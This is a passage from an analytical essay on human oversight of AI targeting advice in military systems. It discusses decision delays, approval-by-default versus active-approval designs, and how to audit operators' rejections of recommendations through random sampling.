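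Giving operators time to refuse a system's advice helps only if they get better information in that time, as the Patriot and Vincennes cases showed. In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan, leaders slowed their decisions to question an AI system's logic. Hill and Blair, who cite the simulation, see this delay as a problem for forces that need speed, but it would be worthwhile if the questions exposed bad advice.

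Commanders also have to decide what happens if an operator doesn't respond in time. If strikes go ahead unless an operator stops them, a strike will proceed even when the operator is too busy to review it. Requiring active approval prevents this, which protects civilians better when a force is choosing whom to attack but could be fatal when a missile is approaching a ship.

Logging is difficult because a mistaken strike may be discovered, but a genuine target that an operator rejected often is not. A force could investigate a random sample of rejections with other sensors. Suppose operators reject 100 recommendations and investigators check 20 of them, finding that eight recommendations were correct. The best estimate is that operators rejected 40 correct recommendations, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60. The investigators would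 also have to work without seeing the system's original label, or they could repeat the error they were trying to measure.
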